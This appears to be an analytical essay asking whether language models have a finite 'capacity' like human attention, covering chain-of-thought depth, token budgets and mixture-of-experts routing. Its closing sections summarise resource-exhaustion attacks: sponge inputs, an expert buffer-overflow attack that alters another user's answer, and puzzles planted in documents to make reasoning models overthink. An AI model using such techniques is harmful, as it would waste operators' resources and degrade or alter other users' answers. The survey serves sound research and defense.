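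Shin attributes this to how models interpret the instructions, not to a bottleneck in perception, although it resembles perceptual load shutting out an irrelevant object. An experiment with written radiology cases supports this explanation. Each case described a nodule and a dangerous condition elsewhere. When Shin asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, the models mentioned the other condition in 8 to 53% of cases. When told to report only the nodule, they never mentioned it. The second instruction asked for less work but led to more omissions, so the omissions depended on the scope of the instruction, not the amount of work.

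Omissions are also weak evidence about what a model has processed. A person who missed the gorilla can't look at the scene again, but a transformer keeps the keys and values for the whole image in its cache and can use them to answer a later question. A better test would measure whether the distractor changes the answer to the main task.

*Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) reports such a measurement, from a task similar to Lavie's. Models saw strings of letters such as BBCBB and had to respond to the one in the center. They were almost always right when the outer letters called for the same response, but were right only 40 to 60% of the time when the outer letters called for a different one. Distractors clearly influence these models, but to test Lavie's prediction, researchers would also need an easy and a hard judgment about the same central letter.

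### The best case for a finite capacity

A language model's capacity must have some limit, because the model can't represent an unlimited amount at one position. In *United Minds or Isolated Agents?*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) use attention entropy to estimate how much of that capacity is in use. Attention entropy is zero when a head gives all its weight to one token and ln k when it divides the weight equally among k tokens. They interpret it as the number of chunks of information the model is handling. It rose with task complexity and fell when the model reasoned in writing, even though the text became longer.

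The counting limit might also reflect something more general than counting. Across 103 models, it correlates with total parameter count at 0.69. Dai and Fan also report a correlation of 0.74, across 24 models and after allowing for general capability, between the limit and the length of software tasks that models can complete, as measured by the evaluation organization METR. This connection would be surprising if the limit were only a quirk of repeated letters.

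Some of the tests may also be too strict. The lack of a clear threshold is evidence only against theories with a constant limit, such as Lavie's, and not against Kahneman's. A flexible allocation policy could explain why doing some pairs of tasks together doesn't reduce performance. The idea of limited capacity also leads to the sensible advice to remove irrelevant text, ask one question at a time and keep the steps in order.

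This is a reasonable case for limits, but a weaker one for a common pool. Attention entropy measures how widely a head spreads its weight, not how much of a supply it uses. Larger models may count further because they have better counting mechanisms rather than more of a general supply. The advice would be equally good if interference were the cause. And if allocation can explain both a drop in performance and the absence of one, the idea of a pool explains very little. Navon made the same complaint about resource theory in humans.

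| Test | Result so far |
|---|---|
| A second task does more harm than equally long text | Passed for one task in Claude Sonnet 5 and by three of Emura and Sugawara's seven models; most other comparisons show no reliable difference |
| It harms unrelated tasks | Partly passed; the costs are mostly small, and on contracts and papers the more similar task did more harm |
| Performance is level, then falls | Passed for counting alone; distractors often do harm gradually, and larger grids did not cost proportionately more |
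| Different loads add up in one measure | Not passed; the one detailed attempt found different traces for different loads, and nobody has tested additivity properly |

Language models show dual-task costs, and a few of these costs remain under good controls. But no model has passed all four tests, and the costs vary more between tasks and models than we would expect if the tasks drew on a single pool. Interference explains this variation more easily, although few of these experiments measured how much the tasks' representations overlap.

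The experiments also cannot show whether any limit lies within a single forward pass, because most of the models could write at least a brief explanation before answering, and some could write thousands of tokens. A model that fails under those conditions may have run short of some resource during one pass, made an early mistake and built on it, or reached its token limit.

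## When does the amount of computation vary, and can it then run out?

A transformer applies the same number of layers in every forward pass, but the number of passes it makes to produce an answer can vary. A model that writes a chain of thought of T tokens makes T extra passes before it answers. These passes must happen in sequence because each one starts from the token that the previous one produced. A 32-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning therefore applies 32,000 layers in sequence. The total computation depends on how many tokens the model writes, so it can run out if something limits that number.

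### How written steps add depth

The cup problem shows what the extra passes can do. As before, shuffle A moves the cups in places 1, 2 and 3 in a circle (1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 1), and shuffle B those in places 3, 4 and 5. A single pass probably needs more layers as the list of shuffles grows. A model that can write only has to note, after every shuffle, which cup stands in each place:

| Shuffle | Cups in places 1 to 5 |
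|---|---|
| None yet | 1 2 3 4 5 |
| A | 3 1 2 4 5 |
| B | 3 1 5 2 4 |
| A | 5 3 1 2 4 |
| B | 5 3 4 1 2 |

Each line depends only on the line before it and the next shuffle. Writing a line takes one lookup in a small table, which a constant number of layers can do. A list of 1,024 shuffles takes 1,024 lines, and a longer list takes more lines with the same number of layers.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved a general version. With T written tokens, a transformer of constant depth and constant precision can solve any problem that Boolean circuits with T gates can solve. Its width only has to grow with the logarithm of the input length. The proof spends one token on each gate:

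1. Number the gates so that each comes after the gates it depends on.
2. At every position, store the type of the next gate and the two earlier values it needs.
3. An attention head fetches those two values, and the feed-forward block applies the AND, OR or NOT.
4. The model writes the result as its next token, where later steps can fetch it.

If the chain's length T can be any polynomial in the input length, a transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. These include problems that most researchers believe lie outside TC0, the bound on a single pass. Very short chains add little because a shallow circuit can check all possible chains in parallel. For example, ten binary tokens allow only 1,024 chains. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) found that a chain adds more serial power if its length grows in proportion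 to the input.

The gain comes from writing results down, not from extra positions alone. Suppose a model computes an intermediate result in layer 30. Later positions can read it through attention only from layer 31 onwards, when almost no layers remain. Once the model has written the result as a token, it can use it from layer 1 in the next pass. Padding tokens such as dots don't carry results back to the first layer.

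The theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist, and it allows different weights for each input length. But Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on a version of the cup problem with all 120 orders. Even shallow models solved the task with a chain of thought, while accuracy without one was mostly around 20%, no better than guessing one of five cups. A third group of models was trained to predict the same intermediate results within a single pass and did not solve the task, so the chain did more than give the models extra examples to learn from.

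### Does the supply rise with demand?

In Kahneman's model, people put more effort into harder tasks. A forward pass doesn't use more computation when the task is harder, but reasoning models, which developers train to write a chain of thought before answering, write more on harder problems. OpenAI tells developers to expect from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem.

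In 2025, Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues compared the number of tokens reasoning models use with human response times. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, they gave people and models seven types of problems, and the problems that took people longest also took the models the most tokens. Hu and Wang (2026) report in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* that for DeepSeek-R1, the correlation averaged 0.57 within a problem type and was 0.97 across types. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because it is based on only seven averages, one for each type.

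Part of the match could come from reading, since long problems take people longer to read. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found a correlation of 0.67 between the length of a problem and people's response times. Even after the effect of length was removed, response times had a highly significant correlation with the number of tokens that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B wrote. Hu and Wang tested finer differences in arithmetic, such as sums with and without carrying. The harder version got more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons.

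In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) reached a much more negative conclusion. They infer that the length of a model's reasoning reflects how closely a problem resembles the training data. They trained a 380-million-parameter model on 500,000 mazes, together with the steps that a search algorithm takes to solve them. The number of steps measures difficulty exactly. On new mazes from the same generator, the length of the model's reasoning roughly followed difficulty, but on mazes of a different style, the relationship vanished. The model solved only 5 of 100 grids without walls, which are the easiest problems, and on some of them it kept writing until it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens.

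A small model that copies one algorithm may not be a good guide to large models, which are trained on far more varied problems. But the length of a large model's reasoning doesn't always match what the problem requires either. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) found that many problems for which models write long chains of reasoning can be solved with little or none, and that models often reach the right answer and then abandon it as they continue. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that ordinary models told to reason step by step also write longer answers to harder questions, with a proportional increase similar to that of reasoning models.

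Reasoning models also differ in kind from Kahneman's model, in which effort is a rate. They always work at nearly the same rate, one pass per token, and handle a hard problem by taking more passes. The number of tokens therefore corresponds to response time rather than pupil size.

Developers can usually set how much a model should reason. Hu and Wang found that the low, medium and high settings of two GPT-OSS models hardly changed the length of their reasoning in arithmetic. They concluded that the setting imposes an upper limit and that training determines how much the model writes within it. This resembles Kahneman's finding that a higher payment hardly widened people's pupils, whereas a harder task did. Hu and Wang's result doesn't hold for every model. *Exstill* (Wei, 2026) reports that raising the effort of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 increased its average score on eight reasoning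 tests from 67.1% to 76.3%, using about 2.5 times as many tokens. At the lower setting, the model evidently stopped too early on some questions, although it could have written more. This is the closest parallel to Kahneman's claim that the effort people supply falls short of what a task demands even well below their maximum.

More tokens help only on some questions. In *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), length made little difference on easy questions, where accuracy was high anyway, or on the hardest, where it stayed low. Length mattered on questions that the model got right only some of the time, where accuracy was best near the typical length of a correct solution. Only these questions look resource-limited in Norman and Bobrow's terms. The comparisons use lengths that varied by chance, so they don't prove that forcing a model to write more would help. Writing more doesn't help with counting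 identical letters, where reasoning brought no median gain.

### When the tokens run out

Two limits can cut reasoning short. One is the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can accept, including the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. The other is a cap on output tokens, which developers set to control cost. Generation stops when the model reaches either limit. OpenAI warns that this can happen before any visible answer appears, and recommends initially reserving at least 25,000 tokens.

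Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, write the constraint as

reasoning tokens + answer tokens ≤ budget

They measured its effect on Qwen3-8B, a model that can answer with or without reasoning, using 1,319 school arithmetic problems. With a budget of 256 tokens, the model solved 87.5% of the problems when it answered directly and 18% when it reasoned first, because 98.6% of its chains hit the limit. With 512 tokens, the figures were 93.1% and 56.9%. At that budget, 37.4% of the chains finished, and 99% of those led to the right answer. Of the rest, 31.8% did, thanks to a method for extracting a number from the unfinished text. These figures account for the overall result:

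0.374 × 99% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 56.9%

Reasoning caught up with direct answering only at 2,048 tokens. The larger Qwen3.5-27B did worse under the same 512-token cap because it writes longer chains. It finished 0.7% of them and solved 18.4% of the problems, compared with 95.5% when it answered directly. A more capable model can run out sooner, because running out depends on the budget relative to the length of the chain the model would write without a cap.

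Several other experiments also indicate that whether a model runs out of tokens depends as much on how it reasons as on the problem. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), a cap of 2,048 tokens cut the average accuracy of a Qwen model with four billion parameters from 62.4 to 31.9%. Two versions trained to be brief scored 61 and 62.3% with about as many tokens. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) tested GPT-5 on adding binary numbers, which in theory takes only a constant number of layers. With medium reasoning effort, the model used up its token budget on 3 to 25% of the problems, depending on their format.

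Losing part of a chain doesn't always reduce accuracy much. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) deleted the end of finished chains and added a sentence telling the model it had enough information to answer, leaving it room to do so. Keeping three quarters of the chain barely reduced accuracy, and keeping one quarter preserved nearly half of the correct answers. *Broken Chains* (2026) found large differences among four leading models on competition mathematics. With a tenth of the usual tokens, Grok still solved 83% of the problems, while the OpenAI and DeepSeek models solved none. A Gemini model solved 67% without reasoning but only 17% with a truncated chain, so partial reasoning can be worse than none.

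If the answer fails because reasoning has used up the tokens, giving the answer its own tokens should help. Nie and colleagues tried this by passing unfinished reasoning to a second step that only answers. On harder mathematics problems, with 4,096 tokens for reasoning, accuracy rose from 71% to 74%. The method also answered easy problems directly and allowed extra tokens for the second step, so the gain doesn't come only from separating reasoning and answering.

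A token budget closely resembles the pool that Navon and Gopher described. A model writes as many tokens as a problem seems to need, up to a limit, which matches their formula supply = min(demand, limit). Unlike Kahneman's capacity, this supply has a natural unit, the token. Two tasks can also compete for tokens even if they use entirely different attention heads and directions in the residual stream. For example, if a model has 4,000 tokens, and an algebra problem and a legal question would each take 2,500, it can finish either one but not both.

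The way a model divides its supply of tokens can also change. Anthropic's developer guide *Task budgets* describes a setting that shows some Claude models a running count of the tokens they have left. In its example, a model checks code for security problems with a budget of 100,000 tokens. It uses 5,000 to write its first request, 2,800 to read the result and 4,000 for the next step of reasoning, which leaves 88,200. Reading and reasoning therefore use the same budget. The model is supposed to pace itself to finish within the budget, but it may overrun, and only a separate cap on output is strict. Without a countdown, the division is cruder, because the reasoning comes first and the answer gets whatever tokens are left.

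### More layers for some tokens

Other designs vary the work within a single pass. According to *Looped World Models* (2026), the Universal Transformer introduced running the same layers repeatedly, and used Alex Graves's adaptive computation time (2016) to determine when to stop. After each repetition, a small unit outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each token, and the token stops once the sum of its numbers reaches a threshold just below 1. A token with outputs of 0.6 and 0.5 stops after two repetitions, while one that gets 0.1 each time needs ten.

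Interest in such looped or recurrent-depth models revived in 2025. Ouro, a family of looped language models, went through the full modern training process and can adapt its computation to the input. Huginn was trained with up to 32 loops and could run with 64, according to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*. *LoopFormer* (Ciccone, Taati and Jeddi, 2026) points out that most looped models before 2026 used a fixed number of loops. Its model accepts a compute budget and performs well with fewer or more loops.

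Looping has now reached large models, but in its least flexible form. *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* (Maier, 2026) describes the new flagship of the Chinese company Z.ai, a 750-billion-parameter model that runs one block of layers twice. According to the machine-learning writer Raschka, Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model, runs all 22 of its layers twice, for a depth of 44. In both models, the depth is greater but still the same for every token. *Looping Beyond Twice* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for stopping at two loops. In large mixture-of-experts models, the gains from further loops shrink quickly and can turn into losses.

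In September 2026, Raschka also discussed rumors that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped model. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* guesses that it has three or four loops. Even if that guess is right, it doesn't settle whether the number of loops varies from token to token.

Early exit instead reduces computation by letting a token leave a deep model before the last layer if the prediction already seems certain. Nie and colleagues cite proposals for this from 2022 and 2023. But later tokens may need keys and values from the layers that the token skipped, so the software has to fill them in or compute them afterwards.

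Some recent methods use early predictions only to save time. In *Looped Models are Fast Multi-Token Predictors* (Bosselut, 2026), a looped model drafts several tokens with few loops and then checks them with all its loops. *LoopD* (Liu, 2026) reports that a similar method made one model up to 5.76 times as fast, with exactly the same output. These methods generate predictable text faster because more of the drafted tokens pass the check, but the model still uses all its loops to check every token it keeps.

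None of these designs creates a pool by itself, because two tasks can share loops just as they can share layers, and a token that takes ten loops doesn't leave fewer for the next token.

### A limited number of places

Routing is different, because tokens can exclude one another. In a mixture-of-experts layer, a small component called the router chooses which feed-forward blocks, or experts, each token goes through. Some tokens may all get the same expert. Many training systems therefore set a limit on how many tokens an expert accepts from a batch, the group of tokens that the hardware processes together:

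places per expert = capacity factor × tokens × experts per token / number of experts

With 64 tokens, 8 experts, one expert per token and a capacity factor of 1.25, this gives 1.25 × 64 × 1 / 8 = 10 places per expert. There are 80 places for 64 tokens, which would be plenty if the tokens spread out evenly. Suppose instead that the router assigns them like this:

| Expert | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
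|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens assigned | 22 | 12 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Tokens processed | 10 | 10 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Tokens left over | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The layer leaves out 14 tokens while 30 places stay empty. *X-MoE* (2025), a training system, keeps the tokens to which the router gave the highest weights and drops the rest. A dropped token stays in the text, and its residual stream passes to the next layer without that expert's contribution. Many models have shared experts that process every token. In *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), where experts select their tokens, an average of 2.7% or 8% of tokens per layer, depending on the version, got no routed expert, but the shared experts still processed them.

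If any token could use any of the 80 places, no token would have to go without one. Rerouting surplus tokens to experts with free places is meant to make this possible. In *CIPHER-MoE*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2026) compared rerouting these tokens with dropping them while training large models on specialized material. They were surprised to find that dropping gave better results, and they think the rerouted tokens disturbed what the other experts had specialized in. The experts are evidently not interchangeable, so a shortage at one of them is closer to Kahneman's structural interference than to the exhaustion of a shared pool.

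If a model drops tokens while serving users, and a batch contains text from several of them, a token may be dropped because of someone else's request. The same prompt could then get a different answer depending on what else is in the batch. Whether tokens are dropped has little to do with the prompt's difficulty, since a simple text whose tokens are all routed to the same expert would overload it more easily than a varied and difficult one.

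Dropless routing avoids the problem by letting each expert process however many tokens it receives. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that uses it. The report found no meaningful difference in quality between capacity factors from 1.0 to 1.5, and early training steps took about 15% longer without a limit. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) also chose dropless routing, but found it performed about as well as routing with a limit when there were 256 or more experts.

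Limits are still in use, though. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists dropping tokens among the common methods in production, but there seems to be no count of how many models use it. Even without a limit on places, the hardware can run out of capacity. In *CIPHER-MoE*, a tenth of the experts in DeepSeek-V4-Flash received over 88% of the work on specialized material, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran out of memory before completing a single training step. With dropless routing, an overloaded expert takes more time or memory instead of skipping part of the computation.

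### Competing for a turn in a layer

Mixture-of-depths, a 2024 design that *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) cites, applies the same idea to whole layers. A router scores all the tokens in a text, and only the highest-scoring ones go through the layer. The others skip both its attention and its feed-forward block. If a layer has room for 8 of 64 tokens, the other 56 skip it. The total computation is fixed in advance, but which tokens receive it depends on the input.

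This is closer to a shared pool than anything in an ordinary forward pass. The places in a layer are general-purpose, every token competes for them, and the router can divide them differently for each text. They also behave like perceptual capacity in Lavie's theory, because the layer always fills all 8 places. If only five tokens are relevant to the task, three irrelevant ones get in. If twelve are relevant and score higher, no distractor gets a place. Distractors should therefore have less influence when there is more relevant material, with a threshold at eight, and here the cause is a limited capacity that is actually full.

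The parallel is weak in two ways. The limit applies only in layers with such a router, so a distractor that one layer excludes can still affect the output through other layers. And when a model generates text, it can't compare a new token with tokens it hasn't generated yet. It has to estimate whether the new token would have been among the top scorers, so tokens no longer strictly compete with one another. Widely used models don't seem to include this design.

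### Which of these are pools?

The table checks each case against the four conditions for a pool.

| What varies | Where tasks would compete | Does it meet the conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of loops or layers per token | Within one token | No, because one task's use leaves no less for another |
| Places at an expert | Within a batch | Mostly, but each expert has its own supply |
| Places in a mixture-of-depths layer | Within a text, separately in each layer | Yes, when the model processes many tokens at once |
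| Tokens for reasoning and answering | Within a whole answer | Yes |

Among widely used models, the clearest example of a limited supply of computation is therefore the token budget for a whole answer. Developers usually choose the size of this budget. They can raise the cap from 2,000 to 20,000 tokens, if the context window allows, without changing what the model can do in one pass.

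## Is "saturating computation" a meaningful description of an attack?

A token budget can run out, but people who say that an attack "saturates a model's computation" may have something else in mind. The phrase could mean that an attacker

1. makes a forward pass run out of operations
2. poses a problem that needs more layers than the model has
3. adds content that weakens the influence of other content
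4. fills a limited number of places that several users share
5. makes the model write far more tokens than usual, or keeps its servers busy.

Strictly speaking, a system is saturated when demand exceeds a finite supply, so that further demand goes unmet or displaces other work. A full context window and busy servers fit this definition. Extra tokens can also weaken the influence of others, but that is a different mechanism from saturation. A problem that needs more sequential steps than the model can perform affects little besides its own answer, and a forward pass can't run out of operations.

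### Running out of operations

In a dense model, the number of operations in a forward pass depends only on the architecture and the context length. The hardware carries out all of them, so a difficult sentence in the prompt does not cause other sentences to go unprocessed.

Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) came close to testing this in *Sponge Examples*, where they searched for inputs that make a neural network use as much energy or time as possible. For image classifiers that scale every picture to the same size, the worst pictures raised energy use by only 1 to 3% in a simulation of a chip that saves energy by skipping multiplications by zero, even though the researchers knew the networks' weights. On GPUs, the difference was too small to observe reliably. These classifiers were not transformers, but they too carry out the same operations whatever the picture shows.

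### A problem that is too deep

A model that has to answer immediately may have too few layers to follow five cups through a million shuffles, in which case it will get their final positions wrong. That failure is no reason to expect a wrong answer if the same prompt also asks for the capital of Peru, because the model can use the same layers for both problems.

Errors can spread from one problem to another if the second answer depends on the first. For example, a model that loses track of the cups will also fail to name the color of the cup that ends up in place 1. Two problems may also interfere because training has led the model to use the same mechanism for both. So anyone who claims that a very hard puzzle disrupted a model's other behavior has to explain how the two are connected, not just show that the puzzle was too hard.

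### Content that competes

Added text can reduce the influence of existing text through competition in the softmax and interference between features. "Saturation" is a poor name for this because an attention head's weights sum to one from the first token onward, so the head has no unsaturated state.

The amount of added text is also a poor predictor of the harm. In experiments by Gao, Chen and Huang, replacing a tenth of the filler with passages on the question's topic could lower accuracy considerably without changing the prompt's length.

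### Taking someone else's place

Mixture-of-experts models that limit the number of tokens per expert can literally be saturated. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024) showed in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* that one user's text could then change the answer to another user's question, at least in principle.

They used Mixtral-8x7B, an open model with eight experts per layer that sends each token to two of them. The standard version has no limit and is not vulnerable, so they added one. Their batch held eight prompts of 12 tokens, or 96 tokens in all. With a capacity factor of 1.6, each expert had

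1.6 × 96 × 2 / 8 ≈ 38 places

In a batch of eight prompts, seven came from the attacker, and the last was the victim's, which asked for 1 + 1. The model assigned places at each expert in batch order. An automated search found attacker prompts whose tokens filled all the places at one expert, leaving out a token from the victim's prompt. The model's most likely answer changed from 2 to 1.

The conditions were very favorable to the attacker, who controlled most of the batch and its order and could see the model's output probabilities. The model was also already unsure, giving the right answer a probability of 26% and the wrong one about 20%. The attack failed when the capacity factor was 2 or more, when the victim's prompt came first, or when the batch was in random order. Hayes and colleagues call the experiment a toy setting and leave open whether such attacks are a practical risk.

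But the experiment does show a load displacing other work. Diluted attention can't explain the victim's wrong answer, because the victim's prompt contained none of the attacker's text. The attack also goes beyond an availability attack, which makes a service slow, costly or unreachable without aiming to change its answers.

Later models have largely avoided this problem by not dropping tokens. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model that drops no tokens during training or use. After each training step, the software makes overloaded experts slightly less likely to receive tokens and underloaded ones slightly more likely. Training also includes a very small penalty for severe imbalance within a single text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a successor that keeps both methods.

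Without a limit on its load, a crowded expert causes delay instead. Companies often spread a model's experts over several GPUs, which all have to wait for the slowest one. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an even load across experts is not the same as an even load across devices. A model that balances its load on ordinary text may not balance it on text chosen to disrupt that balance.

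*RepetitionCurse* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that extremely uniform text sends most tokens to the same few experts. The number of operations stays the same, but a few GPUs do most of the work while others are idle. When Mixtral runs on eight GPUs, each GPU holds one expert per layer. If every token goes to the same two experts, two GPUs each do four times the work they would do if tokens were spread evenly.

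The measured delay was smaller because the experts account for only part of the processing time. When whole batches consisted of such text, the time to the first output token rose by 114 to 148% in four versions of Mixtral and by 20 to 30% in most models with more experts. When only half the requests were of this kind, it rose by 44 to 65% in Mixtral.

Placing the most affected experts on different GPUs reduced the imbalance in some configurations but made no difference in others. Another option is to bring back a limit on how many tokens each expert processes. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) reports that dropping 12% of the overflowing tokens made one version of Mixtral 85% faster. But if the limit applies to a batch that several users share, one user's tokens can again displace another's.

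Some serving software is designed to keep one user's requests from affecting another's outputs. *Detent* (2026) describes a system in which a request gets the same output whatever else is in the batch. The system prevents differences caused by the order in which the hardware adds numbers. But it assumes that each output depends mathematically only on its own input, which is not true if users compete for places at an expert.

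### Making the model write more

Attackers can do much more when the number of forward passes can vary. Shumailov and colleagues found that sponge examples often raised the energy use and response time of language models about thirtyfold. A text can split into more tokens without getting longer. For example, one typo in a rare 16-letter word raised its token count from four to seven. Unusual input can also make a translation model write much more than it should.

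The attacks were much more effective when the attacker knew the model's weights. Inputs designed with this knowledge increased a translation model's resource use by a factor of 26 to 43, depending on the hardware and the measure. Inputs developed on one model and then tried on others increased resource use by a factor of only 1.6 to 3.3.

The researchers also tested Microsoft's Azure translation service. Inputs of 50 characters raised its response time from a millisecond to as much as six seconds, and some translations ran to thousands of characters. Computation may have increased by less than this factor of 6,000. The researchers suspected that the service stored earlier results, and a millisecond is very fast for a neural network to translate from scratch.

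Reasoning models gave attackers a new target because they may write thousands of tokens that the user never sees. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of failure. In overthinking, the model stays on its task and eventually stops, but writes far more than it needs to. In unbounded drift, the model strays from the task and may repeat itself until it reaches a limit.

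Researchers usually measure the severity of such attacks by an amplification ratio, the resources used by a malicious request divided by those used by an ordinary one. *ReasoningBomb* (2026) borrows this idea from network security, where attackers send small requests that trigger much larger replies.

In *OverThink* (2025), Kumar, Roh and colleagues planted a long, irrelevant puzzle in documents that a model consults to answer a question. They designed it so that the user would still get a correct answer and notice nothing. The table shows their results for OpenAI's o1 on five sets of questions.

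| Questions | Usual reasoning tokens | Tokens under attack | Factor | Usual accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current facts | 570 | 7,150 | 13 | 91% | 95% |
| Short encyclopedia passages | 160 | 7,440 | 46 | 100% | 100% |
| Murder mysteries | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6 | 74% | 72% |
| Locations of objects | 720 | 7,320 | 10 | 34% | 30% |
| Assigning people to teams | 1,180 | 7,540 | 6 | 56% | 64% |

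The puzzle added about 6,400 to 7,300 tokens regardless of the question. The factor of 46 is so high mainly because o1 normally needs very little reasoning for the encyclopedia questions. An amplification ratio is therefore hard to interpret without the absolute token counts.

Token use also didn't match how difficult people would judge the problems to be. Three models used an average of 8,923 tokens on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, fewer than half as many as they used on a much more elementary kind of puzzle.

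Kumar and colleagues later tested coding agents, which write and run programs. Planted puzzles multiplied reasoning tokens by up to 2.8 in Claude Code, 4.3 in Codex and 12.7 in OpenCode, although their abstract gives a maximum of 17. All the programs still passed their tests. Newer models were not more resistant. Under attack, Claude Fable 5 wrote about 3,900 reasoning tokens per question, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7.

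### When the servers are full

Longer outputs can saturate the servers as well as raise the bill. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) cites earlier work that found energy use and response time to be directly proportional to the length of the output. Suppose that a service can process 100 requests at once, that an ordinary request takes 10 seconds, and that six arrive every second:

- If all requests are ordinary, about 6 × 10 = 60 places are in use.
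- If 5% of them take 13 times as long, the average request takes 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 130 = 16 seconds, and 96 places are in use.
- If 6% of them do, the average is 17.2 seconds. The service would need 103 places, so a queue forms and keeps growing.

Real servers are more complicated, but this is saturation in every sense. Requests share a supply of places, so a place used by one is unavailable to others, and waiting times change abruptly once demand exceeds the limit. Saturation can also happen without an attacker. According to Zhang and colleagues, heavy traffic after the launch of DeepSeek-R1 and the underestimated computing demands of its reasoning used up the available capacity and disrupted the service.

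Shumailov and colleagues point out that limiting how many requests each user can send is not enough, because the attack makes each request use more computation. They recommend measuring how much computation ordinary inputs use and stopping any request that uses far more. When o1 answers questions about current facts, a limit of 2,000 reasoning tokens would reduce the amplification from 13 times to about 3.5 times.

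But a limit mainly protects the company that pays for the computation. If the model works on the planted puzzle first, it may reach the limit before it gets to the user's question. Kumar and colleagues note that users could pay for incomplete or empty answers. They suggest basing the limit on the user's question alone, since an attacker who controls only a web page can't change the question. They also suggest monitoring the model's reasoning for signs of a planted task.

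Their tests of existing defenses were discouraging. Three commercial or open-source detectors for malicious prompts flagged none of the attacks, since the puzzles contained nothing forbidden. The other two defenses had mixed effects:

| Defense | Type of planted puzzle | Reasoning tokens relative to normal | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model removes irrelevant text | Generic | 6 times | 0% |
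| Another model removes irrelevant text | Written to fit the document | 0.8 times | 30% |
| Another model paraphrases the text | Generic | 0.5 times | 50% |
| Another model paraphrases the text | Written to fit the document | 1.5 times | 40% |

Accuracy without an attack or a defense was 60%. Paraphrasing looks better than filtering, but the accuracies are all multiples of ten, which suggests that each test used very few questions. (The text also gives 40% instead of 30% for one of the filtering results.)

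*SMTrap* (2026) proposes a more specific defense for puzzles that require a long search, in which the service would recognize them and pass them to conventional software with a fixed time limit. This should work well for familiar kinds of puzzles but offers less protection against new ones. Zhang and colleagues find that most methods for shortening a model's reasoning are designed to save money in ordinary use, and few were designed with an attacker in mind.

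### Did anything run out?

Some authors say that overloading a model weakens its safety training. This counts as exhaustion only if the model runs out of some resource, and several other explanations predict similar results.

If a developer tells a model to always answer in French, the model might comply until someone adds a long, demanding task to the prompt, and then answer in English. The added task may have used up capacity that the model needed to follow the instruction. Alternatively, the task may have been written in a style that was rare in training, so the model never learned to follow the instruction in that setting. The instruction may also have lost influence among many other instructions, or the prompt may have become too long for the model to handle well, regardless of what the added text said.

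An experiment could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time:

| Explanation | Change that should bring back the French answers |
|---|---|
| Exhaustion | Make the added task easier but keep the text nearly the same |
| Unfamiliar input | Present an equally demanding task in an ordinary style |
| Diluted instruction | Repeat the instruction, or remove competing ones, but keep the task |
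| Length alone | Shorten the prompt but keep the task as demanding |

More than one explanation could be true, and the changes may be hard to separate. For example, repeating an instruction also makes the prompt longer, so the experiment would need a control with other text of the same length.

Even if the effect depended only on the added task's difficulty, the cause could be competition for one mechanism. To show that the task exhausted a common pool, researchers would have to show that the effect passes the four tests for a pool, including harm to unrelated tasks and a decline that begins once spare capacity is gone. They should also check whether the model worked on the added task at all. If it ignored the task and still answered in English, the task can't have used much capacity.

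The most helpful step would be to name the quantity that ran out and measure it independently. This is easy for a token budget, because the software records when a model reaches its limit. It is also possible for places at an expert in a mixture-of-experts model, which Hayes and colleagues counted. Nobody seems to have identified a comparable quantity that hard tasks use up inside a dense forward pass.

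*OverThink* partly tests whether an attack can exhaust a model's capacity over a whole answer. The planted puzzle added only about 340 tokens to most prompts but caused thousands of tokens of extra reasoning. If this reasoning used up capacity that the user's question also needed, accuracy should have fallen. Across nine models and five sets of questions, it fell by an average of about 2 percentage points. The drop was 1 to 2 points on four of the sets and 5.6 points on the murder mysteries, where eight of the nine models did worse.

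The results on the mysteries may show that doing two things at once hurts performance. However, no control had the model read the puzzle without solving it, so the added text could also be the cause. The researchers also wanted to leave the answers intact, so their results show that a model can do a lot of extra work with little harm to its main task, but not that it always does.

### The case for keeping the word

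One could defend "saturation" as a functional description, meaning only that the more a prompt requires of a model, the worse the model does at everything else, whatever the mechanism. Psychologists have used "capacity" in this way for decades without agreeing on what it consists of. The description is also useful in practice, because developers can use it to anticipate problems with long, complicated prompts before anyone knows the cause.

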